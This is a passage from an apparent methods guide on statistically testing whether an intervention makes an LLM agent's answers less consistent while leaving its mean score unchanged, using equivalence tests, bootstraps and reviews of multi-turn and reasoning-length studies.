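The number of requests can also be misleading if many are near-copies. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems made by putting different names and numbers into templates. Problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. With 20 templates, going from five to ten problems per template lowered the standard deviation of a model's score by only about 2%. If the airline's 100 requests came from ten templates and were as closely correlated, they would estimate the mean only about as precisely as 13 independent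 requests. The airline should collect requests from many different sources, and a pilot to measure the correlation should cover at least 15 of them.

### Floors, ceilings and copied answers

The model may always fail or always succeed on many items. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, about 80% of the problems gave the same result on all five runs. Items whose success rate stays at 0 or 1 under every condition add nothing to the change in W and dilute the average. But the test shouldn't consist only of items with middling success rates. A right-or-wrong item with a success rate of 0.5 already has the largest possible variance, so it can't become less consistent.

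The test needs some items the model almost always gets right and some it almost always gets wrong, all of which the intervention could plausibly affect. If the airline tested only routine requests, the new instructions would lower the mean from 95% to 85%, and the result would look like an ordinary loss of accuracy.

Choosing requests based on their baseline results would bias the comparison. Before the change, about 77 of the 100 requests would give the same result five times in a row, although each has a true variance of 0.0475. If the airline kept only those 77, baseline W would be zero, and W would appear to rise in the next run even if the instructions stayed the same. If it kept only the 23 with mixed results, baseline W would be about 0.21 and would appear to fall. The airline should choose its requests using a separate pilot, then collect new baseline samples.

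Stored answers can make a model look perfectly consistent. Anand sent repeated scoring requests through a service that saved responses, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as identical copies. The judges' random variation appeared to be zero. Anand discovered the problem because he had recorded the identifier attached to each response. (Prompt caching, which saves the model's calculations on the input, is a different feature and doesn't by itself repeat an old answer.)

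A cache can also produce a false rise in W if the service has saved answers to the old instructions from earlier tests but has none for the new ones. The baseline would then contain copies of saved answers, while the new condition would contain only fresh samples.

Reusing a random seed for several samples of one request can return identical outputs, as a cache would. If the interface accepts seeds, each call should use a different one.

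### What to settle before the run

The airline should write down the following before it sees any results:

- the exact text of the old instructions, the new ones and the sham, and the temperature for the positive control
- the list of requests, their sources and the reasons for which a request can be excluded
- the number of requests and samples, and the schedule of interleaved calls
- the model version, decoding settings, tools and starting state of the database, with a new session for every call
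- a different seed for every call where seeds are available, response caching switched off, and a log of response identifiers and times
- the judge's version, instructions and temperature, the number of times it scores each answer, and a way to hide from it which condition an answer came from
- how to score refusals, timeouts and empty replies, using the same rule in every condition
- the equivalence margin for the mean, the smallest rise in W that would matter, and the statistical tests for both
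- the results from the controls that would make the airline stop and look for a fault

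## Testing for more spread and an unchanged mean

The airline now has five scored answers to each of its 100 requests under the old instructions and five more under the new ones. To conclude that the new instructions induced unreliability, it must show that W rose and that the mean over items stayed the same. An ordinary significance test can establish that W rose but not that the mean stayed the same, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

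Drug regulators also check both the average and the spread. For generic versions of the blood thinner warfarin, the US Food and Drug Administration (2012) recommends a study in which each person takes both the generic and the brand-name product repeatedly, partly to compare how much the drug's behaviour varies within one person. Liu, Wang and colleagues report in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (2026) that China and the United States compare both average exposure and within-person variability for selected drugs where small changes in dose are dangerous. A manufacturer hopes to show that neither has become worse, whereas the airline suspects that its agent has become less consistent while its average has stayed the same.

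Each of the airline's two tests can use the usual 5% error rate, because the airline makes its claim only if both succeed. If either half of the claim is false, the airline will make the claim wrongly only if the test of that half gives a false alarm. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) uses it to simplify the testing of generic drugs. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) contrasts it with the more familiar way of combining tests, where each test needs a stricter error rate. An airline that tried ten sets of instructions and reported whichever looked worst would need that stricter rate, because it would have ten chances of a false alarm.

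### Showing that the mean stayed the same

Suppose the new instructions lowered the mean by 5 points. With a standard error of 2.8 points, an ordinary test would miss the fall about 57% of the time, and it would miss it more often with fewer requests. An evaluator who treated a non-significant result as proof of equality would therefore be more likely to reach that wrong conclusion with less data. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, cites a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in one psychology journal made this mistake, accepting the results as showing no effect.

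Drug researchers once tried to repair the ordinary test by also requiring an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. If a study met that requirement and found no significant difference, they declared the two products equivalent. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that this rule can fail a study for being more precise. In the paper's example, differences of up to 20 units are acceptable. A study that observes a difference of 10 with a standard error of 6 passes, but with a standard error of 2 it fails, because the difference is now significant.

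The two one-sided tests procedure avoids this by reversing the burden of proof. The evaluator first fixes an equivalence margin, M, which is the largest change in the mean that will still count as no change. One test then tries to rule out a fall of M or more, and the other tries to rule out a rise of M or more. If d is the observed change in the mean and SE is its standard error, the two test statistics are

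(d + M) / SE and (M − d) / SE

and both must exceed a critical value, about 1.66 for 100 items. With no observed change, a standard error of 2.8 points and a margin of 5 points, both are about 1.77, so each test gives a p-value of about 0.04.

An evaluator can reach the same decision by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on its own side. This match holds for the symmetric interval used here, but Berger and Hsu warn that it doesn't hold for every kind of interval. The airline's interval is about ±4.6 points, just inside the margin.

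This result is fragile because an observed change of more than about a third of a point in either direction would push one end of the interval past 5 points. With a standard error of 2.8 points, most runs would produce a larger change than that by chance. Even if the true change were zero, the airline's test would succeed only about one time in ten. An 80% chance of success would take about 270 requests with five samples each. The rise in W is much easier to demonstrate, so the equivalence test determines how much data the airline needs.

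If the airline cares only about these 100 requests, not the larger set they came from, the standard error falls to about 2 points and the chance of success rises to about 60%.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, provides tables of the number of items an equivalence test needs when each model answers each item once. The number depends on how often the two models disagree about individual items, not on how difficult the items are. His formula is

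n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √(disagreement rate) / M)²

and he describes it as giving an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero. The chance is actually about 60%. The value 0.842 allows for failure on one side only, but an estimate can miss the margin on either side, so the second number should be 1.282, as in Lakens's version of the calculation. Evaluators who use Singh's tables should therefore add about 38% to the counts.

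### Choosing the margin

Schuirmann says the margin should be chosen by experts in the subject, "not by the statistician!" Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking which is the smallest result that would change a decision. For an airline with 10,000 requests a month, a fall of 5 points means 500 more wrong answers, which may well be too many to count as no change. But halving the margin means testing four times as many requests.

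*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies a 5-point margin on practical grounds. The study compared eight models with similar scores, and the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points, so a 5-point difference would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points, for readers who would choose a different one.

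*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. The airline's right-or-wrong scores have a standard deviation of 0.42, so a margin of 0.2 standard deviations would be more than 8 percentage points, which is too lenient.

The margin also has to be smaller than any effect the evaluator wants to rule out. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when extended reasoning fails, reports equivalence within 5 points but also counts a 5-point effect as support for a rival explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the equivalence result is therefore compatible with that explanation.

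An evaluator who can't justify one margin can report the smallest one that would have passed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, does this to avoid choosing a threshold. For a symmetric interval, the smallest passing margin is the size of the observed change plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 4.6 points for the airline. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the smallest passing margin alongside a 5-point margin fixed in advance. One model passed at 5 points, while another, tested on the same number of items, would have passed only with a margin of 12. The smallest passing margin describes the precision of the data, but someone still has to decide whether a change of that size matters.

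Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none had stated a numerical equivalence margin in advance.

### Testing the rise in within-item variance

The change in W is an average over requests, so the calculation starts with each request separately:

1. For each request, calculate the corrected variance under each set of instructions, and subtract the old value from the new one. A request with five successes before and three after goes from 0 to 0.30, so its difference is 0.30.
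2. Calculate the change in that request's success rate as well, here from 1.0 to 0.6.
3. Average both differences over the 100 requests. This gives the observed change in W and the observed change in the mean.
4. Draw 100 requests at random from the list, putting each one back before the next draw, and keep all ten samples of every request drawn. Average the differences again.
5. Repeat the draw several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the change in W, and the middle 90% gives the interval for the equivalence test of the mean.

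This resampling procedure is a bootstrap. It imitates the uncertainty that comes from having tested one set of requests and not another. In the airline example, the expected change in W is 0.104 with a standard error of 0.015, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.13. The interval excludes zero by a wide margin. It would also exclude a minimum rise of 0.03, if the airline had decided in advance that anything smaller didn't matter. (A rise of 0.03 means 6 more disagreements per 100 pairs of attempts.)

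The bootstrap draws requests rather than individual answers because the five answers to a request are not independent: they share whatever makes that request easy or hard. If the airline treated its 500 answers under the old instructions as independent, it would calculate a standard error of 1.9 points for their mean, about half the correct value of 3.7. The same mistake has little effect on the standard error of the change between conditions when there are five samples per request. With 50 samples per request, however, it gives a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 2.1, so the airline could report a significant change in the mean that was due to its choice of requests.

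*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares models with human cultural norms, ran each prompt 190 times and treated each run as a separate participant. The models' outputs were deterministic, so the 190 runs were one observation repeated, and the test statistics were much larger than those in the human study. The researchers recognised the problem and switched to other tests.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of six models' advice on giving up smoking, handles repetition more carefully. It averages five answers for each combination of user persona and question, then bootstraps the 48 paired differences for each model. Averaging suits its question about the mean but discards the variation among the five answers. To estimate W, an evaluator would calculate the variance of the five answers for each combination, then average those variances over combinations.

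It may seem safer to draw requests at random and then also redraw the five answers within each request. The job site Indeed tested both methods on its engineering blog by simulating a model with 70% accuracy. With 100 inputs and five runs of each, the 95% interval from drawing whole inputs contained the true accuracy in 94.8% of trials. Redrawing the runs as well raised this to 99.0%, with intervals about 31% wider than necessary. The observed averages already contain the randomness of the runs, and redrawing counts it again. (The simulated inputs differed little in difficulty, which exaggerates the gap.)

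Redrawing answers also biases the estimate of W. Some answers appear more than once in the redrawn set, and duplicates always agree, so with five samples the variance shrinks by a fifth on average. The airline's bootstrap results would centre on 0.083 instead of 0.104. Indeed's simulation covers accuracy, not variance, but the change in W is also an average of one number per request, so drawing whole requests should work about as well for it.

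If several requests share a source, such as a template, the airline would need to draw them as a whole group in the bootstrap. Miller describes standard errors for tests that ask several questions about the same passage, and thinks the published intervals for some reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow because they ignore this grouping.

### What shuffling the samples tests

A permutation test can also give a p-value. For each request, the airline pools the ten answers, randomly labels five of them "old" and five "new", and recalculates the change in W. It repeats this several thousand times, and the p-value is the proportion of shuffled changes at least as large as the observed one. The shuffled changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so almost none would reach the observed 0.104.

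The shuffling assumes that the instructions had no effect on the results for any request. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the instructions changed the results for at least some of these requests, but not that the mean stayed the same. If the new instructions only lowered the success rate on routine requests from 95% to 85%, W would rise and the test would probably reject. The test also covers only the requests in the list and doesn't give an interval for the size of the change.

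When requests may have changed in ways that leave W the same, the airline can keep each set of five answers together and randomly decide, for each request, whether to swap the "old" and "new" sets. A swap reverses the sign of that request's difference in variance. The test then checks whether those differences are balanced around zero. It allows for reshuffling, where a request moves from 95% to 5% and its variance stays the same. Both kinds of shuffling require records that link each answer to its item. *The Deterministic Horizon* based its equivalence test on three run averages and couldn't run a stronger paired test on 5,000 items because it hadn't linked the results across conditions.

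### Graded scores

Suppose a judge scores the agent's replies from 0 to 10. On one request, the five scores are 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 before the change and 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 after it. The mean is 7 both times. The squared distances from the mean add up to 2 before and 20 after, and dividing by K − 1 = 4 gives variances of 0.5 and 5.

The airline can average the differences in variance over requests exactly as it did for right-or-wrong scores. But on a graded scale a few very erratic requests can dominate that average. The log variance ratio measures proportional change instead:

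ln(variance after / variance before)

For this request, the log variance ratio is ln(10), or about 2.3. A value of 0 means no change, and 0.69 means that the variance doubled. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used this ratio to compare how 50 models answered questionnaires under different prompts. Asking the models to simulate a human reduced the variance between models by about 61%, a log ratio of −0.94. This result measures disagreement among the models and not the consistency of any one model.

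Five samples give very little information about one request. If scores follow a normal distribution, the log variance ratio with K = 5 has a standard error of about 1.1, so the tenfold rise in the example is compatible with anything from almost no change to a rise of nearly a hundredfold. Averaging over 100 requests reduces the standard error to about 0.11, which is small enough to detect a typical rise of around 25%. If the effect differs between requests, the standard error will be somewhat larger, and the bootstrap over requests accounts for this.

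The log ratio can't be computed when either variance is zero, which makes it unsuitable for right-or-wrong scores with few samples. About 77 of the airline's requests would have no observed variance under the old instructions. The log ratio also needs equal numbers of samples in both conditions. With normally distributed scores, three samples before and ten after, the average log ratio would correspond to a rise in variance of about 59% even if nothing had changed.

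The Brown–Forsythe test relies less on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. It replaces each score with its distance from the median of its condition and tests whether the average distance differs between conditions. In the example, the distances are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1 before the intervention (average 0.4) and 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 after it (average 1.6), which gives a p-value of about 0.10. The classical variance-ratio test, which assumes normality, gives about 0.047 for the same ten scores, so the conclusion from a single request can depend on the choice of test.

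With many requests, the airline should measure each score's distance from the median for the same request and condition, average the distances within each request and condition, and then compare the pairs of averages. Running the test on all 500 scores per condition at once would compare total spread instead. It would find no difference in the right-or-wrong scores from the main example, because their total variance is 0.1771 both before and after the change. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) applied Levene's test, which is closely related, to whole collections of texts before and after a language model rewrote them. Total variance was the right quantity there because the researchers wanted to know whether different texts had become more alike.

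A mixed model can estimate the change in the mean and the change in variance together. It gives each item its own usual score and, if there is enough data, its own usual variance. With x = 0 before the intervention and x = 1 after it, the model is

score = item's usual score + βx + error

ln(variance of the error) = item's usual log variance + γx

The change in the mean is β, and the within-item variance is multiplied by exp(γ). The airline would test whether β lies within the margin and whether γ is above zero. Such a model can use unequal numbers of samples and include other influences, such as the time of day. But it relies on assumptions about the distribution of the scores, which often fail when many replies receive full marks.

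*Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) uses two mixed models to examine whether the chat history affects how similar a language model's replies are to one another. One predicts the average similarity between pairs of replies, and the other predicts the standard deviation of those similarities. Neither outcome measures how good the replies are. Average similarity is a measure of consistency, so a stable average in that study wouldn't show that the model's mean score was unchanged, as induced unreliability requires.

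For right-or-wrong scores, the success rate determines the variance, so there is no separate variance to model. The counterpart is a logistic model in which each item has its own log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the spread of those log-odds across items can differ between conditions. If the spread shrinks while the mean score stays the same, W has risen. In the airline example, the two groups of requests go from log-odds of about 2.9 and −2.9 to about 1.7 and −0.2. The usual version of the model assumes that log-odds follow a normal distribution across items. Two distinct groups clearly violate that assumption, so the bootstrap is a better choice for the airline's data.

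### When the mean moves too

An ordinary loss of accuracy can also raise W, so if the mean has moved, the airline needs to ask whether W rose by more than that movement can explain. Consider two other revisions of the instructions, A and B, which both lower the mean by 4 points:

| | Old instructions | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on routine requests | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
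| Success rate on unusual requests | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Within-item variance, W | 0.0475 | 0.0815 | 0.1775 |
| Chance that two attempts both succeed (pass^2) | 72.3% | 64.9% | 55.3% |
| Chance that at least one of two succeeds (pass@2) | 81.8% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

Revision A only makes the agent worse. Revision B makes it worse on routine requests and better on unusual ones, so the gains offset part of the loss in the average score.

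The last two rows distinguish these cases. If no request improves, the chance of at least one success in two attempts can't rise. For right-or-wrong scores, this chance is m + W, so W can't rise by more than the mean falls. Under A, W rises by 0.034, less than the 0.04 fall in the mean. Under B, it rises by 0.13, more than three times the fall. If the mean rises instead, the corresponding check uses the chance that both attempts succeed, m − W, which can't fall unless some request gets worse.

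The airline can therefore test whether pass^2 fell and pass@2 rose. If both happened, W rose by more than the mean changed, in either direction. Under the original new instructions, pass^2 falls by 10.4 points with a standard error of about 3.5, and pass@2 rises by 10.4 points with a standard error of about 2.9. Both changes are about three standard errors or more, so 100 requests with five samples each are usually enough. This test needs no equivalence margin and is far more likely to succeed than the equivalence test on the same data. However, it supports a weaker claim, because the mean may still have changed.

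The same limit helps in choosing the margin, because an ordinary loss of accuracy within a 5-point margin can raise W by up to 0.05. The airline's rise of 0.104 is about twice that. If the rise were 0.03, the equivalence test could rule out an ordinary loss as the explanation only if the margin were less than 3 points.

Dividing W by m(1 − m), as the intraclass correlation in effect does, doesn't solve the problem. Under revision A, the ratio rises from 27% to 41%, although the agent has only become less accurate.

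With graded scores, W can rise by more than the mean moves even if no item improves, so the test with two attempts doesn't apply. Variance still depends on the mean when the scale is limited, since an item that averages 9.5 out of 10 has less room to vary than one that averages 7. The airline can use scores from the old instructions to estimate how variance usually depends on an item's mean, predict each item's variance at its new mean, and test whether the observed variances exceed the predictions. The result depends on how well the estimated relationship fits, particularly near the ends of the scale.

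### Four possible verdicts

In the table below, W has risen if the whole 95% interval for its change is above zero, or above the smallest rise that matters if the evaluator set one. The mean is equivalent if the whole 90% interval for its change is within the margin. The airline's expected result belongs in the first row, but with only 100 requests, an actual run would more often fall in the second.

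| W has risen | Mean is equivalent | What the evaluator may say |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The intervention caused induced unreliability, with any change in the mean smaller than the stated margin. |
| Yes | No | Scores vary more within items, but the mean may have changed too. If pass^2 fell and pass@2 rose, an ordinary loss or gain of accuracy can't explain the whole rise in W. |
| No | Yes | The mean stayed within the margin, and there is no clear evidence of lost consistency. Calling W unchanged would require an equivalence test of its own. |
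| No | No | The experiment has not established a loss of consistency or an unchanged mean. If the interval for the mean excludes zero, the evaluator can report a change in accuracy. |

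## Experiments on longer conversations and longer reasoning

Customers often make a request over several messages. A passenger may ask for a refund and mention the cancelled connection only two turns later. Two large studies have measured how splitting a task across several turns affects both the average score and the spread of scores, and a third examined how errors vary with the length of a model's reasoning. In most of their comparisons the average score also changed, so the extra spread may partly reflect the change in accuracy.

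### Giving a task piece by piece

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into short pieces that together carry the same information. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later turns.

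The researchers gave the instructions to 15 models in three formats: whole, as a list of all the pieces in one message, and piece by piece, with at most one new piece per turn. They ran each combination of model, instruction and format ten times at temperature 1, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. GPT-4o-mini played the user, chose which piece to reveal next and reworded it to fit the conversation. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so an early mistake didn't rule out success.

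Compared with whole instructions, the piecemeal format lowered the mean score by 39% on average. The list format kept about 95% of the original performance, so splitting and rewording alone did little harm. In the piecemeal format, the 90th percentile of each instruction's scores fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose by 112%, to about 50 points. The researchers conclude that models in conversation mainly lose reliability and lose little ability. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. In a smaller test with 31 instructions and two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to produce the effect.

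These figures come from the May 2025 preprint. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* cites the conference version and reports the same 39% fall.

### How much of the wider gap the lower mean could explain

On the four tasks with right-or-wrong scores (code, database queries, calls to software functions and maths problems), the published means, averaged over the 15 models, fell from about 84% to 49%. Such scores can vary much less when their mean is near 84% than when it is near 49%. The total variance m(1 − m), calculated for each model and task and then averaged, rose from 0.105 to 0.224. If the within-item share of that total had stayed the same, W would have risen by about 114%, almost exactly as much as the reported gap did.

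The percentile gap is a coarser measure than W and has to be calculated separately. Suppose success rates follow a U-shaped beta distribution, with many items near 0 or 1 and fewer in between, and W makes up half the total variance in both formats. With ten runs per item, lowering the mean from 84% to 49% would then widen the expected gap from about 25 points to 48. The published results imply a rise from about 24 to 50, although they also include two tasks with graded scores. On these assumptions, the lower mean could account for most of the reported rise.

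The mean can fall without widening the gap. An appendix to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* illustrates this with a model that always fails on the same instructions and always succeeds on the rest, which keeps the gap at zero. The reported rise shows that failures weren't confined to a fixed set of instructions, but not that conversation affects consistency separately from accuracy. Comparing the rise in W with the fall in the mean can't settle this either, because W can't exceed 0.25 on right-or-wrong items and the mean fell by 0.35.

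The small fall in the 90th percentile is also weaker evidence than it seems. With ten right-or-wrong runs, the 90th percentile is 100 whenever at least two runs succeed. An item whose success rate fell from 95% to 30% would still have a 90th percentile of 100 about 85% of the time. Under the beta distribution above, the average 90th percentile would fall by about 23%, but in the study it fell by 16%. Good runs may therefore have declined slightly less than the lower mean alone would predict, though the graded tasks could also explain the difference.

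The simulated user also adds variation. With whole instructions, a model received identical text in all ten runs, but in the piecemeal format the wording and order of the pieces could change from run to run, so the gap includes the effect of different inputs. This variation is realistic, since real customers also phrase things differently, but it means the piecemeal runs are not repeated samples of one fixed input.

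In a few of the results, the mean barely changed. On table captions, which the researchers scored by similarity to reference captions, Cohere's Command A went from 27.7 to 27.9 and Microsoft's Phi-4 from 23.9 to 23.2. In an extra translation test, where each turn added two sentences to translate, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 with the whole document and 42.1 piece by piece. These results would be good places to look for induced unreliability, but the paper gives only mean scores for translation, and its main results average the gap over tasks.

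### Lowering the temperature in a conversation

The researchers also tested whether a lower temperature would restore consistency. They used ten instructions from each of the four right-or-wrong tasks, ran each one 20 times per condition, and varied the temperature of both the assistant and the simulated user. The table gives the average percentile gap in points.

| Model and format | Assistant at 1 | Assistant at 0.5 | Assistant at 0 |
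|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole instruction | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, list | 20.2 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o, piece by piece, user at 1 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o, piece by piece, user at 0 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole instruction | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, list | 20.2 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, piece by piece, user at 1 | 49.8 | 46.8 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, piece by piece, user at 0 | 38.5 | 28.0 | 30.5 |

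Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero removed most of its inconsistency when it received its instructions all at once. In conversations that gave the instructions piece by piece, its gap stayed near 30, even with the user's temperature also at zero. Lowering the temperature didn't consistently help GPT-4o-mini. With the user's temperature at 0.5, its gap rose from 31.7 to 40.5 as its own temperature fell from 1 to 0.

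With 20 runs and the usual interpolation, a right-or-wrong item has a gap of 100 only if it has at least three successes and three failures. An average gap of 30 therefore means that about 12 of the 40 instructions had clearly mixed results at temperature zero. If the 40 instructions are treated as a sample from a larger set, each piecemeal figure has a standard error of about 7 or 8 points. GPT-4o's fall from 41.0 to 31.8 could therefore be partly chance, but the difference between 2.8 and about 30 is much too large to be explained that way.

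The simulated user's temperature mattered more for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-4o. With GPT-4o-mini's temperature at zero, setting the user's to zero as well lowered the gap from 51.0 to 30.5, so a good part of the earlier gap came from differences in what the user wrote. The same change made only a 2-point difference for GPT-4o.

The researchers attribute the remaining gap to small numerical differences, which can alter an early reply and so change what the user says next. Other models in the simulation classified the replies and extracted the answers, which could have added some variation, but the researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid. They report only the gap for this experiment, so it isn't clear whether the lower temperature also changed the mean. For the airline, the result suggests that greedy decoding may restore consistency for single-message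 requests but not for longer exchanges.

Models also tended to answer too early. On code and maths, they averaged 31% in conversations where they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, compared with 64% where they waited until the last fifth. Some instructions may both provoke early answers and be harder, which would exaggerate this difference. Comparing runs on the same instruction avoids that problem. The runs with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 and those with the longest 35.6. This difference is small next to a gap of about 50 points, so reply length explains little of the spread.

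When the user restated all the information in one final turn, GPT-4o's average rose from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it reached with whole instructions. If a conversation has gone wrong, the researchers advise users to ask the model to collect all the requirements, then paste them into a new conversation.

### Conversations with document search

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, from September 2026, extends the method to models that search a collection of documents before they answer. It tests ten models, with seven search methods and without search, on 750 questions that require combining several facts, for a total of 1.5 million simulated conversations. The researchers ran five simulations per case, scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct answer, and kept the best attempt in each conversation. The results below for models with search come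 from queries that included all the user's messages so far.

| | Whole question | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| No search: mean | 23.0 | 19.0 |
| No search: 90th percentile | 31.7 | 27.7 |
| No search: percentile gap | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| With search: mean | 43.6 | 38.5 |
| With search: 90th percentile | 50.4 | 48.5 |
| With search: percentile gap | 13.4 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B with search: mean | 44.3 | 43.6 |
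| Gemma-4-31B with search: 90th percentile | 48.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B with search: percentile gap | 7.6 | 15.0 |

Without search, good and bad runs both became about four points worse, so the gap between them didn't change. With search, the 90th percentile fell by 1.9 points and the 10th fell by 8.2. The gap widened for all ten models, by 5.1 to 7.8 points.

The apparent contradiction between the result without search and the earlier study may come from their very different starting scores. A fall from 84% to 49% gives scores more room to vary than a fall from 23% to 19%, so the same kind of loss could widen the gap in one study and leave it unchanged in the other. The tasks also differed, with one study testing code, queries and summaries and the other testing short factual answers.

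With search, the gap rose by 6.3 points, and the 5.1-point fall in the mean could still explain the whole rise. For five runs, the study's method sets the 10th percentile at 0.6 times the lowest score plus 0.4 times the second lowest, so lowering the worst run by 10 points lowers the mean by 2 and widens the gap by 6. If conversation only lowered scores, the gap could therefore rise by up to three times the fall in the mean, or about 15 points here.

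Gemma-4-31B's result is the closest that either conversation study comes to induced unreliability. Its mean fell by 0.7 points, which would allow the gap to rise by about 2 points, but the gap rose by more than 7. Some of its scores must therefore have improved while others got worse, and its 90th percentile did rise by 3.1 points.

The Gemma result still doesn't establish that consistency fell while the average score stayed the same. Gemma stood out among ten models, and the study reports neither an equivalence test for its mean nor an interval for the change in its gap. Keeping the best attempt also favours the piecemeal format, because a model can answer several times, and this alone might have raised the 90th percentile.

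Search may also be partly responsible for the wider gap. A whole question reaches the search system in the same words on every run, but the simulated user rewords its messages. In one example, a clue appeared in 11 different wordings over 15 conversations. Different wordings can bring up different documents, which would explain why the gap widened only with search. Replaying the same user messages in every run would test this.

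### Bias, variance and longer reasoning

Inconsistent failures also matter for predicting how more capable models will go wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models tend to make the same mistake each time or different ones. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. The main measure, called error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all its error comes from variation between its answers.

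For right-or-wrong items, with squared error and the correct score set to 1, an item's bias² is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to 1 − p. Over a whole evaluation, the variance share is therefore

W / (1 − m)

In the airline example, the share rises from 21% to 66% with the new instructions. When the mean stays the same, the share can rise only if W rises.

If the mean changes, the variance share can rise simply because bias fell. Suppose the airline raised its original agent's success rate on the 20 unusual requests from 5% to 95%, the same as on the routine ones. W would stay at 0.0475, because p(1 − p) is the same at both rates. The agent would be far better and no less consistent, but the variance share would rise from 21% to 95% because nearly all the remaining error would come from occasional failures.

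Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a lower error and a higher variance share at the same time. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. As the models grew, the variance share fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although the upward trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate in every group of questions. On the hardest questions, the share rose because bias fell faster than variance, so the rise doesn't show that larger models gave more scattered answers.

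The same thing happened in a controlled experiment, where the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster as size increased.

### What happens when models reason for longer

The results on reasoning length are more informative about consistency. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Their tests included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, where agents repair real software. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the error formula based on the logarithms of the models' stated probabilities, and found similar patterns with other versions. (Each multiple-choice sample also had different worked examples in its prompt, so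 the measured variance includes some effect of the input.)

When questions were grouped by average reasoning length, those that led to longer reasoning had a higher variance share and lower accuracy. Because both the error and the variance share were higher, variance itself must have been higher, so lower bias alone can't explain the higher share. But these were different, harder questions, so the comparison doesn't show how longer reasoning affects answers to the same question.

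A second analysis compared longer and shorter samples on the same questions. For each GPQA question, the researchers split the samples at the median reasoning length. For SWE-bench, they split them by number of actions. Average accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the variance share was substantially higher in the longer half, which is the pattern induced unreliability would produce.

However, the experimenters did not set the length of these samples, so the result does not show that longer reasoning causes less consistent answers. A model that starts with a doubtful approach may both reason for longer and reach less predictable answers. An airline that capped its agent's reasoning because of this result might not make the agent's answers any more consistent.

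In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues changed the length deliberately by giving models larger reasoning budgets on GPQA. Accuracy improved, and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Since total error also fell, variance itself probably fell for the other models. So a larger budget made their answers slightly more consistent, although samples that happened to be long were less consistent than short ones. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget may help models correct their own mistakes, but the providers don't publish how their budgets work.

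Averaging several attempts reduced variance more reliably. The researchers drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities from groups of up to 32 answers. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

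Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics on the forum LessWrong objected to this inference, mainly because the variance share measures whether repeated attempts lead to the same result, which is different from whether a system is pursuing a goal. *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability* sets out this objection, but it is a weak, second-hand source for the debate, and the forum's automated filter rejected the post.

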